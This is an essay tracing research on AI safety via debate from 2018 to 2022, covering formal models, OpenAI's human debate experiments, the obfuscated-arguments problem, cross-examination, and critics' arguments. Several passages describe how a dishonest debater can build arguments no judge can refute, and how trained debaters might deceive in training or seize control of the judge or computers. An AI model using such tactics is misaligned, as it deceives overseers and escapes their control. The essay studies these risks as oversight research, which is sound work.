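The judge's questions may explain the different outcome, but the subject had also changed, and Irving and Askell did not treat either debate as real data. Both debates preceded OpenAI's longer series of debates on physics problems, which revealed subtler failures.

### A model of when truth wins

In November 2019, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked which questions even a careful judge could settle. Both worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their simplest model, feature debate, the world is a list of features with values between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is some function *f* of those features. The debate works as follows:

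1. Both debaters see all the features. The judge sees none of them but knows how likely each possible world is.
2. The debaters give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, which are numbers between 0 and 1.
3. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. They do not lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check.
4. The judge works out the expected value of *f* given what the debaters have revealed. If this value is *b*, the first debater scores |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and the second debater scores the negative of that.

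The score rewards the answer closer to the judge's final belief, whether or not that belief is true.

Kovařík and Carey proved that optimal debaters give the true answer whenever it depends on no more features than each debater can reveal, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. For example, suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and it is safe if and only if all three of its bolts are sound. All three are, but the judge starts out giving each an independent 1/2 chance of being sound. If each debater can reveal three features, the honest debater shows the bolts one by one, and the judge's confidence that the bridge is safe rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. The opponent can only reveal irrelevant features, such as the color of the paint, which don't change the judge's confidence.

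If the bridge has ten bolts and the debaters still get three statements each, the honest debater can show only three sound bolts. The opponent describes the paint, so seven bolts remain unseen, and the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 128. Both debaters can foresee this, so their best opening answer is 1/128, although the correct answer is 1. If one bolt had been cracked, an honest debater could have proved the bridge unsafe by revealing it. Whether the honest debater wins can therefore depend on which answer is true.

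Kovařík and Carey found other ways for debate to fail. If the question is whether the number of sound bolts is odd, the judge may learn nothing until the last bolt, or may switch sides after every statement. A debater can also stall by raising doubts that take longer to answer than to raise. They suggested treating a score that depends heavily on who speaks first as a warning sign. This check would miss the failure with ten bolts, where the order makes no difference.

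These results assume that the judge starts with the right probabilities, updates them correctly, and has the patience for 2*N* statements. Wrong starting probabilities would usually do no harm with three bolts, because the judge eventually sees every bolt, but they matter a great deal with ten. A judge who began by thinking each of the ten bolts was 99% likely to be sound would end up about 93% confident that the bridge was safe. The guarantee is therefore strongest on questions where debate is least needed, because one debater can present the whole case alone and the opponent contributes nothing. Irving and Askell wanted to exclude such questions from their experiments for this reason.

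The model also leaves out an important part of the 2018 proposal, because its judge ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to reveal. In the original game, the honest debater could claim that all ten bolts are sound and challenge the opponent to name a cracked one. If the opponent could not name one, that would be evidence that the bridge is safe. Kovařík and Carey agreed that such broad claims seem critical to debate's success and hoped to add them later. Their examples are therefore better evidence about judges who consider only the facts in front of them than about debate in general.

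A judge who counts a debater's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it has to know how capable the debaters are. Irving had illustrated this in April with a debate about black swans. Alice says that there are none, or Bob would have found one. Bob says that he can't find one, but that they may still exist. His failure is good evidence only if he is very good at finding swans, and the debate may not show whether he is. In 2018, the proponents had hoped that self-play would prevent unrefutable lies by keeping the debaters equally strong. Irving now doubted that this was enough, since both debaters could be too weak to find a black swan.

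The 2018 paper had already mentioned a threshold and most of the remedies behind the seven questions. It based the threshold on the PSPACE theorem, but in 2019 Irving and Askell admitted that the threshold was a guess. The 2018 paper had also raised the possibility that debate would amplify a judge's faults, mainly in connection with belief bias. Irving and Askell extended this concern to all of a judge's reasoning and morals, and asked whether people who judged testable questions well would also judge untestable ones well. They also explained how people could test the judge assumption before AI systems could debate. They thought a negative result might be more trustworthy than a positive one, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI systems became more capable.

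## 2020–2021: OpenAI's human debates and the obfuscated arguments problem

OpenAI began running debates between people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes a team, including Irving, fixing one fault in the rules after another. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports that most of the faults had a remedy but one did not. Because of that fault, Barnes and Christiano gave up most of what the PSPACE theorem had seemed to offer.

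### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The experiments followed Irving and Askell's plan to have people stand in for AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, the other argued for a worse one, and a layperson judged.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same. The team wanted questions with one clear answer but no single decisive argument for it. They had trouble with a question about slinky springs, because videos show what the spring does but none of the debaters could explain why.

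The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because the theory gives honesty a built-in advantage, which they wanted to see in practice. The high target also let them stop comparing judges' accuracy statistically with baselines, which was slow. Their findings are therefore mostly diagnoses of individual debates, without measured effects.

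The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then tried very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. Later the team screened online workers with a short test, which required them to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected attentive people who knew little physics, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for the remaining failures.

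In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes advertised for people who were very good at argument and deception to play the dishonest debater. By then, the team believed that an honest debater who understood the answer and had practised a little should win.

### Failures and repairs

In the early debates, the two sides exchanged free text, and liars avoided the weak points in their arguments. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The judge could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Liars also did well when they were first to break a problem into parts, because they could choose a misleading breakdown and then fill it with true statements.

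The team replaced free text with rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It has two to four claims and fits into 250 characters, including the statement it supports.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objection is left, or the debate reaches a limit on rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. That decision settles the whole debate.

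The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies. A single proven lie therefore loses the debate, and a claim that both debaters accept counts as true. If honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time under this assumption, the best strategy is honest. But Barnes and colleagues cautioned that the rules might not reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest, in which case training would have no gradual path to honest play.

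The rounds let liars use a new strategy, which was to make several true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute and would find nothing wrong with any of them. The team responded by adding one more question that the debaters could dispute in every round: given everything both sides have said here, which answer is better?

Another problem was who should choose which branch to pursue. When the choice was random, a liar could keep returning to the same pointless question and force a draw. Under the later rules, a debater gives up a small part of the score to choose. An honest debater recovers those points by following a lie to its source, but a liar who searches an honest argument for mistakes finds none and loses the points. This works only if the honest debater knows where the lie is.

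When debaters stated probabilities, the scoring had to change. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. This example fits the suspicion in the 2018 paper that scoring only wins and losses would encourage dishonesty. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one forecast over the other, which one can measure as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The liar then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. Debaters then have no reason to exaggerate, provided that they maximize their expected score and not their chance of winning.

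### Cross-examination

The most important repair dealt with ambiguity. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air inside it, pushing aside more water would cause a spill, but the iceberg doesn't push aside more water. If it means the ice alone, it does push aside more water, but nothing spills. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater didn't have enough space to explain the switch to a judge.

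Asking the liar to clarify does not help much once the liar knows which step is under attack. Cross-examination instead questions an earlier version of the liar. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent may later question that copy, which has seen none of the debate since then, and show its answers to the judge.

A debate about prime numbers illustrates the method. There are eight primes up to 20, but the liar claims nine. The honest debater traces the error to the range up to 10, where the liar counts five primes and there are only four. The liar now says that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first claim, the liar can list 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the second, 5 and 7, which counts 5 twice. The honest debater therefore asks the saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy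 says no, only 7 is left and the second claim is false. If it says yes, the ranges overlap, so adding the two counts does not give the total. If its answer varies, the honest debater asks repeatedly and shows the judge the contradiction.

People can't be copied, so the human experiments needed substitutes for saved copies of the debaters. In one, a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared. In another, each debater had a teammate outside the room, who came in knowing only the earlier part of the debate and answered in the debater's place. Both substitutes are imperfect, and the first depends on the players' good faith.

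Cross-examination also extended the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE, in the game of Irving and colleagues, to NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time. NEXP is like NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

Cross-examination adds power because it in effect commits Alice to an entire computation without her writing it down. A long computation can be laid out as a table with one row for each step and one column for each bit of memory. In the 2018 game, Alice wrote out whole rows, which was possible because each row was short enough for the judge to read. If the rows are exponentially long, she can only describe them vaguely, which leaves her room to change her story. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single entry. The copy doesn't know which entry is in dispute, so it can't adjust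 its answer to suit her. If the table leads to a false conclusion, some entry must conflict with the few earlier entries that determine it, and Bob shows the judge only these entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used a modified form of cross-examination in their 2026 proof that a judge needs to read very little of a debate.

The repair requires Bob to know what the copy will answer and where the bad entry is, in a table larger than any computer could store. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the new game has no equilibrium. A debater lying under cross-examination does best if its opponent, a copy of itself, can't predict its answers but its own saved copies give the same ones. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves and have no way of agreeing on one in secret. The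 2018 case for debate was an argument about equilibrium, so extending debate to harder problems with this rule may have weakened the reason to expect honest answers.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

The February write-up described an early form of the problem that ended the project. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. If friction is ignored, the distances have to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the liar's side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler, but that would have meant weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make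 unnecessary.

By December, Barnes and Christiano believed that a liar could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. A few steps in such an argument are false, but there are too many steps to search through. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly establish that such a number is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, because a standard test shows that it is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The liar says that it has none, and offers two claims:

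- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

The liar picks *X* so that the two claims seem equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but not which one. A debater who could always tell which half to dispute could keep halving the range and find a factor of RSA-2048 after about a thousand correct choices. The liar makes the same complaint about the honest side, saying that the proof that the test works contains a mistake that is too hard to find.

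Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would not be evidence that the number has none.

Their second example, from formal logic, shows how a liar can spread doubt evenly over an argument. To defend a false statement *F*, the liar picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, then argues for *F* in two steps, first that *A* is true and second that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, the first step is false. If *A* is true, the second step is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Exactly one step is false either way, and a debater who doesn't know whether *A* is true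 can't tell which.

The liar then defends each step in the same way. To support *A*, the liar picks another 50% statement, *B*, and claims that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. To support "*A* implies *F*", the liar does the same with a statement *C*. There are now four steps, and again exactly one is false:

| *A* | The other statement that matters | The false step |
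|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
| False | *B* is false | If *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true |
| True | *C* is true | *C* implies that *A* implies *F* |
| True | *C* is false | If *C* implies that *A* implies *F*, then *A* implies *F* |

Each further level doubles the number of steps, but still only one is false. At depth *n* there are 2^*n* steps, so a randomly chosen one is false with probability 1/2^*n*.

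| Depth | Steps at the bottom | Chance that a random check finds the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1% |

At depth 10, someone would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding the false one. An honest debater who pursues one branch and guesses at every fork does no better than a single random check. The example is artificial, since its steps get longer as the tree grows, while a real debate needs them to get simpler. But Barnes and Christiano describe a version in ordinary language. The liar looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this many times, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

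### Why the judge can't tell the difference

A judge who knew that an argument was obfuscated could reject it, but honest arguments can look the same. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a defender who says it probably contains no mistake, and an opponent who says it probably contains one but cannot point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it is obfuscated.

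Neither obvious rule for the judge works. If the judge accepts an argument until someone finds a flaw in it, liars win with obfuscated arguments, but if a debater can defeat an argument just by claiming that it has a flaw somewhere, liars can defeat true arguments. The judge needs to know whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one, as in Irving's example of the black swans. The honest debater may know this only from experience and have no way to prove it to a layperson.

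Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of obfuscation. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater came to believe the conclusion, but an honest argument may not either, because the debater may have relied on intuitions that the judge has no reason to accept. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step being right, but the same was true of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for two physics questions. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Such high confidence is needed because an argument that depends on 30 independent claims, each 96% likely, has only a 29% chance of being right.

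"AI safety via debate" (2018) had already noted that a debater might know of a lie without being able to refute it. Barnes and Christiano claimed as new only that a liar can often create this situation in ordinary language, in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest argument. Their evidence was a handful of argument trees. In April 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that they had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on. Barnes wanted someone to test whether people could tell such arguments from honest ones, but warned that a reassuring result would be weak evidence, because people rarely practise this kind of deception and training could make AI debaters very good at it.

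### The retreat from PSPACE to MA

Like the PSPACE theorem, the proof for NEXP needs debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real ones to have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models would have clever internal representations of problems too large to spell out, and that a debate could unpack just the parts in dispute. In December 2020 they called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that much computing power can verify. In complexity-theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time support only conclusions in the class MA.

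MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power, but Arthur doesn't trust him. Merlin writes one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random coin tosses if he wants. If the answer is yes, some proof will convince Arthur with high probability, and if it is no, any proof will very probably fail. MA is therefore NP with a checker that can make random choices, and complexity theorists generally expect the two classes to be equal. In the 2018 paper, NP was the level a judge could reach without debate, using a single AI system that proposed solutions.

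In a discussion below the December write-up, a reader suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument in language the judge understands, so that the other could quote any unsupported step. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only when the argument is short enough to write down in full. According to the write-up, if there is enough computing power to check every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read through both arguments, and the complicated debate rules would be unnecessary.

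Debate could still help with arguments that are too large for an unaided person but small compared with the computation used in training. It could also help with robust arguments, which fail only if many steps are wrong. In an argument with 1,024 steps that fails only if at least 100 are false, 30 random checks will find a false step about 95% of the time when the argument is wrong. If a single false step is enough to make the argument fail, 30 checks will find that step only about 3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust.

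The argument for the weaker claim was itself partly informal. Barnes told Filan that the proofs relating debate to MA had been a headache and that the team was still not sure they were all correct. The result is fairly clear when every step of an argument is necessary and the debaters have no idea where the flaw is, because the opponent can then do no better than pick a step at random. It is less clear when the argument contains alternative routes to the conclusion. The general point that debate can solve fewer problems if one doesn't assume optimal play did not depend on these details. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had noted it in July 2020.

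In the write-up, Barnes and Christiano also stated a premise that had been mostly implicit. They distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by learning patterns from data. Debate can check only the first kind. Its proponents had therefore been relying on what they called the factored cognition hypothesis, that much of what a model knows has a supporting argument, perhaps a very long one, whose every step a person can understand. Barnes and Christiano still found this plausible for a substantial share of a model's knowledge, but they no longer thought it was enough, because such an argument may be too large for the debaters to search for errors.

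After working through hundreds of similar problems, a physicist may be rightly 90% confident that a problem is easier to solve by considering energy than by considering forces, yet have no reasonably short argument that would give a layperson the same confidence. In principle, one debater could claim that considering energy worked on the first half of those problems and on the second half, and challenge the other to dispute either claim. But neither a person nor a trained network remembers how well a rule of thumb did on each example. By the end of 2020, the people running the experiments thought debate would need a second method alongside it.

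### Responses in 2021

Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". By then Barnes had stopped working on it. Barnes also said that neither Barnes nor Christiano mostly expected developers to train AI systems by debate. They had studied it because experiments with two debaters and a judge are much easier to run than amplification experiments, which need a person for every subquestion. They also studied it because a winning lie in debate should correspond to a failure of amplification. Barnes thought Irving was more inclined to expect developers to use something like debate.

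Amplification also faces the problem of obfuscated arguments. A model may break a question into subquestions that include some it can't answer, and from the outside this can look like a good breakdown. Rohin Shah, in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (January 2021), agreed that both methods were affected but was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice, and hoped that general techniques for making AI systems robust would deal with it. *Debate update* proposed looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later proposed new debate rules as a solution.

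Barnes and Christiano turned to knowledge learned from data. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains their idea with photographs of dogs. Suppose that every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, while some huskies in the new ones are on grass. A neural network may learn to recognize snow. Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions, *z*, that would help people label the photographs. It chooses the instructions with the highest value of

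log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. The second measures how well people who follow the instructions would predict each label *y*ᵢ from its photograph *x*ᵢ. "A husky is a picture with a lot of white in it" and "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the second far more plausible. They then use that description to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labelling. A debate could end by appealing to such instructions where no step-by-step argument exists.

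Barnes called the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Nobody knew how to write down everything a large network has learned in a form that people can understand and a computer can search. The instruction "copy the output of this network" would fit the data very well, but it would leave people trusting the network as before. Barnes thought solving this would be close to solving interpretability, the problem of reading what a network knows from its internal workings. The missing piece was therefore another open problem, probably no easier than the one it was meant to get around.

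In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, the safety researcher Richard Ngo (2021) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments, calling debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research. He argued that a method for training systems that only answer questions would be useful even if it could not train systems that act in the world, because question-answering systems could supply most of the value of scientific advances and help with safety research. He also argued that debate would let people judge an answer by simpler criteria than whether it is good overall, which could make models more capable as well as safer. Finally, he thought debate was specific enough for people to test and try to break, unlike many ideas in the field.

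Ngo gave two reasons not to be discouraged by obfuscated arguments. The first was that the experiments were unusually hard. The physics puzzles sometimes confuse even physics PhDs, and people who can solve a puzzle one way often can't assess another approach. Experts with a few weeks of practice might learn to refute the misleading arguments. The debaters also couldn't make predictions and test them, and people had argued for thousands of years with little progress outside mathematics until they began doing so. The second reason was that OpenAI's team wanted debate to reveal everything a model knows, which is impossible even with a cooperative human expert. Ngo argued that, for safety, debate only has to reveal enough to detect catastrophes, and that harmful actions have consequences people can verify.

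The point about expertise is a fair criticism of the experiments, and more experiments could settle it. The appeal to prediction is weaker in the most important cases, because a debater who warns that a plan will end in disaster can't prove it by letting the plan go ahead. The judge would need some earlier, harmless sign on which the two sides make different predictions. Under Ngo's lower standard, debate would no longer have to work for everything a model knows, but someone would still have to establish the narrower premise that it can bring out the dangerous facts. Ngo did not claim that debate passed every test, and was not convinced that it could remove unsafe goals a model had acquired in earlier training.

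In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such proposals, objected that a strong enough search for sentences that people rate highly will eventually break the people doing the rating. Ngo agreed and said the hope was that debate would fail only after people had used it to find a better way of aligning AI, but had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

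## Critics, 2018–2022: do the assumptions contain the whole alignment problem?

Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo concerned only the premise about the judge. Other critics doubted that debate makes the alignment problem any smaller. The charge that the premises contain the whole problem can mean any of three things, each of which could be true without the others: that the premises nearly state the conclusion, that proving them is as hard as aligning a system directly, or that the usual presentation of debate hides where the difficulty lies.

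Much of the criticism in these years addressed proposals other than debate. Yudkowsky's detailed 2018 critique, published with Christiano's replies inserted, is about amplification. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) discusses about a dozen plans but not debate. John Wentworth and Charlie Steiner criticized debate by name in 2022, but briefly, in polemics against broader families of methods. Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski examined debate much more closely in 2020, and both were less hostile to it.

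### Do the premises state the conclusion?

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges each proposal partly by its outer and inner alignment. A training objective is outer-aligned if people would like a model that pursued it, and inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model. For debate, outer alignment depends on whether honest, cooperative and helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win, and inner alignment on whether the trained debaters actually play that way. If both conditions hold, debate training produces honest and helpful systems.

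A charge of circularity could start from there:

1. For the purposes of debate, a system is aligned if it gives honest and useful answers, both in training and afterwards.
2. Debate produces such a system if honest play wins before the actual judge, training finds the winning play, and the system keeps to it in use.
3. Anyone who accepts these premises has accepted that the system will give honest and useful answers.
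4. Debate therefore offers no reason to expect alignment beyond what its supporters assumed at the start.

None of these critics makes this full argument about debate. Hubinger makes points that support the first three steps but never calls debate circular. He calls it "a very open question" whether honesty wins, and says the answer depends on the questions, the judges and the length of the debate. For example, an argument with many parts might be hard to defend whether or not it is true. If so, the honest debater would sometimes lose. Hubinger uses the same phrase about recursive reward modeling, a method in which earlier AI systems help people evaluate later ones, so his doubt is not specific to debate.

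Steiner came closer to the charge in December 2022. The argument was that debate, amplification and ordinary training on human ratings all reward claims that people find convincing, but people make systematic mistakes and find some lies more compelling than the truth. Steiner concluded that a method that works only if people become rational is not a solution. This objection disputes the judge premise, and it could be right even if the argument for debate is not circular.

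A reader asked Steiner how such training could end in catastrophe, since any reasonable supervisor would discourage an AI from killing everyone. Steiner answered that the supervisor would discourage the AI only from getting caught, but added that a good training objective should reward the best actions, not just ensure survival. The disagreement is therefore partly about what debate has to achieve, as it was when Ngo proposed that debate need only reveal catastrophes.

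The weakness of human judges is also a problem for other approaches. *Cat-Belling Problems*, an essay mostly drafted in 2021 and published years later, explains why clever alignment schemes don't interest its author. In a comment on the essay, another skeptic of debate conceded that a judge with average abilities would be disastrous, but pointed out that human alignment researchers would also disagree, and somebody would have to decide who was right. This is a good answer to anyone who would leave the work to human experts instead. It is less reassuring about training, because AI debaters, unlike human experts, would practice persuading one particular judge over many rounds.

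Soares argues that several plans assume away the alignment problem. One is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything, which Soares paraphrases as "Wouldn't it be nice if the tricky problems were solved". According to Soares, nobody knows how to make a highly capable system keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Truthfulness is a more complicated goal than making diamond, which is only carbon atoms in a certain lattice, because it depends on what the operators believe and on what counts as manipulating them. If researchers could reliably direct a system at truth, they would already have solved the harder problem.

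Soares's objection does not apply directly to debate, because debate's proponents don't start by assuming that the debaters are truthful. They propose a game that would give debaters who care only about winning a reason to be honest. To apply the objection to debate, a critic would have to show that the proponents' reasons for expecting the game to do this already assume honest systems.

The circularity argument fails at its last step. The premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion, and this does not make a geometric proof worthless. An argument is circular in a damaging way only if nobody can support its premises without already accepting its conclusion. In the prime-counting game, arithmetic alone shows that a truthful player with enough computing power can win, regardless of any AI system's goals. Before researchers have a powerful system to train, they can also measure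 how often people judge debates correctly.

The charge that debate's assumptions contain the whole alignment problem would be stronger if researchers could never confirm that honesty wins except on questions whose answers they already knew. If results on easy questions correctly predicted who would win debates on hard ones, and experts worked out the answers to the hard ones only afterwards, the charge would be weaker.

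### How much can the rules contribute?

Demski, who was unsure that debate could rely on breaking answers into checkable steps, looked for a different argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). The argument assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would convince the judge that it is bad. A bad rebuttal is also a bad argument, so it has a defeater of its own. Demski's game works as follows:

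1. One debater makes a proposal, and the two take turns replying. After each turn there is some chance that the debate ends.
2. The judge assesses each new statement as though nobody would refute it.
3. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gains one point, and the opponent loses two.
4. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing for that turn.

Suppose someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This persuades the judge, so the second debater gains a point and the first loses two. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. The judge agrees, the scores move the other way, and the second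 debater concedes.

The two-point penalty is meant to make conceding more attractive than lying. Suppose a debater has no honest replies left but has a convincing lie, and there is a 10% chance the debate will end before the opponent can expose it. With a one-point penalty, lying would earn the debater one point and lose it again 90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 points. With a two-point penalty, lying loses 0.8 points on average.

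This scoring is no longer zero-sum, and Demski quoted Vojtěch Kovařík's warning about such changes. Suppose pointing out a real but complicated flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but may keep quiet if it means both debaters lose. Demski accepted that the worry applies when the debaters are not already playing honestly.

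A bigger difficulty is that true statements may have convincing false rebuttals. In the comments, Rohin Shah considered the worst case, in which every statement, true or false, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge. No scoring rule could then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski conceded this and withdrew most of the case for the new scoring, but still hoped that false rebuttals would be harder to find during training than true ones.

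This exchange is more useful for judging circularity than any of the openly hostile texts. Debate rules can exploit an advantage that truth already has over lies, but they cannot create one, so the proposal depends heavily on the central claim of 2018 that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But that claim is about arguments and the people who hear them. Someone could establish it without knowing anything about an AI system's motives, so it does not simply restate the conclusion.

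Shah also pointed out that debate gives the debaters a task that amplification leaves to people. Amplification requires people to find a way to divide any question they cannot answer. Debate requires only that a suitable division exists and that people can check each step once they see it, but the debaters must be powerful enough to find the whole division. Shah treated this requirement as equivalent to assuming that training finds the game's only equilibrium.

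### Is proving the premises as hard as alignment itself?

A critic could accept that the premises differ from the conclusion and still deny that they are any easier to establish. The argument would concentrate on training:

1. Debaters are worth having only if they can solve problems that people cannot, and this requires them to search widely for plans that work.
2. Training rewards them for winning. A debater that searches widely for ways to win may find some outside the rules, such as taking control of the judge or the computers.
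3. The method is safe only if the debaters want to win within the spirit of the rules, or never consider anything else.
4. A debater that wants to win at any cost may behave identically in training, as long as it has no opportunity to cheat successfully.
5. Researchers therefore have to establish what a capable system is really trying to do, which is the problem they hoped debate would help with.

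In a 2022 discussion with Shah, Steven Byrnes made an argument close to the first three steps, and he thought Yudkowsky's view was similar. He first argued that the debaters would be either capable enough to break out of the game or too weak to make a decisive difference to the world. He soon withdrew this as a false choice, because a system might try to win while respecting the spirit of the rules.

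Byrnes thought the simplest version of debate had a more than 50% chance of producing destructive motives. Byrnes reasoned that the reward would make the system value some aspect of winning, but give it no direct reason to care either way about taking over the world. The system would then judge a takeover, like anything else, by whether it helped to get more of what the system valued.

Shah replied that people try to win arguments without trying to seize power, and saw no reason a capable AI could not do the same. Shah had been describing a scenario in which developers only scale up debate, without tools for inspecting the models, and happen to survive. Shah thought a 50% chance of doom from that approach was plausible, perhaps 30%, and called the estimate very unstable. The two held similar views of the danger but disagreed about whether anyone knew enough to rule out a good outcome.

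Neither of them took the fifth step. Yudkowsky had come closest in 2018, when he wrote about amplification. One hope for amplification was that a model trained to imitate a good person exactly would share that person's values. Yudkowsky argued that a machine capable of such exact imitation would already have to be extremely capable in general. Developers would need a way to trust it before they could begin, and if they had one, they could use it to align a powerful AI system directly. He concluded that the method could not produce an aligned powerful AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence.

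Yudkowsky also objected that combining aligned parts does not make the whole aligned. If many kind people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their kindness has no influence on what the computation does. Christiano would need a further premise about how the parts' values carry over to the whole, and Yudkowsky did not know which premise he wanted to use.

Christiano accepted many of the difficulties but rejected this account of the plan. He proposed starting with weak systems that do no harmful optimization, combining them into a stronger system without introducing any, and repeating the process. Each new system would be only a little more capable than the trusted one supervising it. The plan did not rely on perfect imitation or on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. To Christiano, Yudkowsky seemed to think the remaining problems were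 about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. Christiano did not understand why, and said that rival approaches would face most of them too.

Within debate, Yudkowsky's point about imitation applies only to the model that imitates the human judge, because the debaters learn by playing the debate game and don't need a perfect imitation of a person for their training. Irving had called the problem of imitating the judge unresolved in 2019. How damaging it is depends on how much easier it is to judge one narrow dispute than to imitate a whole person, and researchers can study that with weaker models.

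Hubinger found two further obstacles to inner alignment in a version of debate where each debater can cross-examine earlier copies of the other and inspect their internal workings. A debater can win by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is being deceptive. First, the second debater has to defend the second-best answer and so argue for things it does not believe, which means developers can't simply penalize all deception. Second, the debaters need practice at catching deceptive models, which seems to require developers to create the kind of model they want to avoid.

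The conflict over penalties depends on the rules. Under the 2018 rules both debaters may give the same answer, and in Demski's game the second debater can concede at once, so neither game forces anyone to lie. Demski counted this as an advantage, because developers who had a tool for detecting lies could then penalize both debaters for lying. The problem of finding examples is harder to avoid. A tool that reliably detected deception would be valuable with almost any other training method, so if debate is safe only with such a tool, much of the solution has to come from outside debate.

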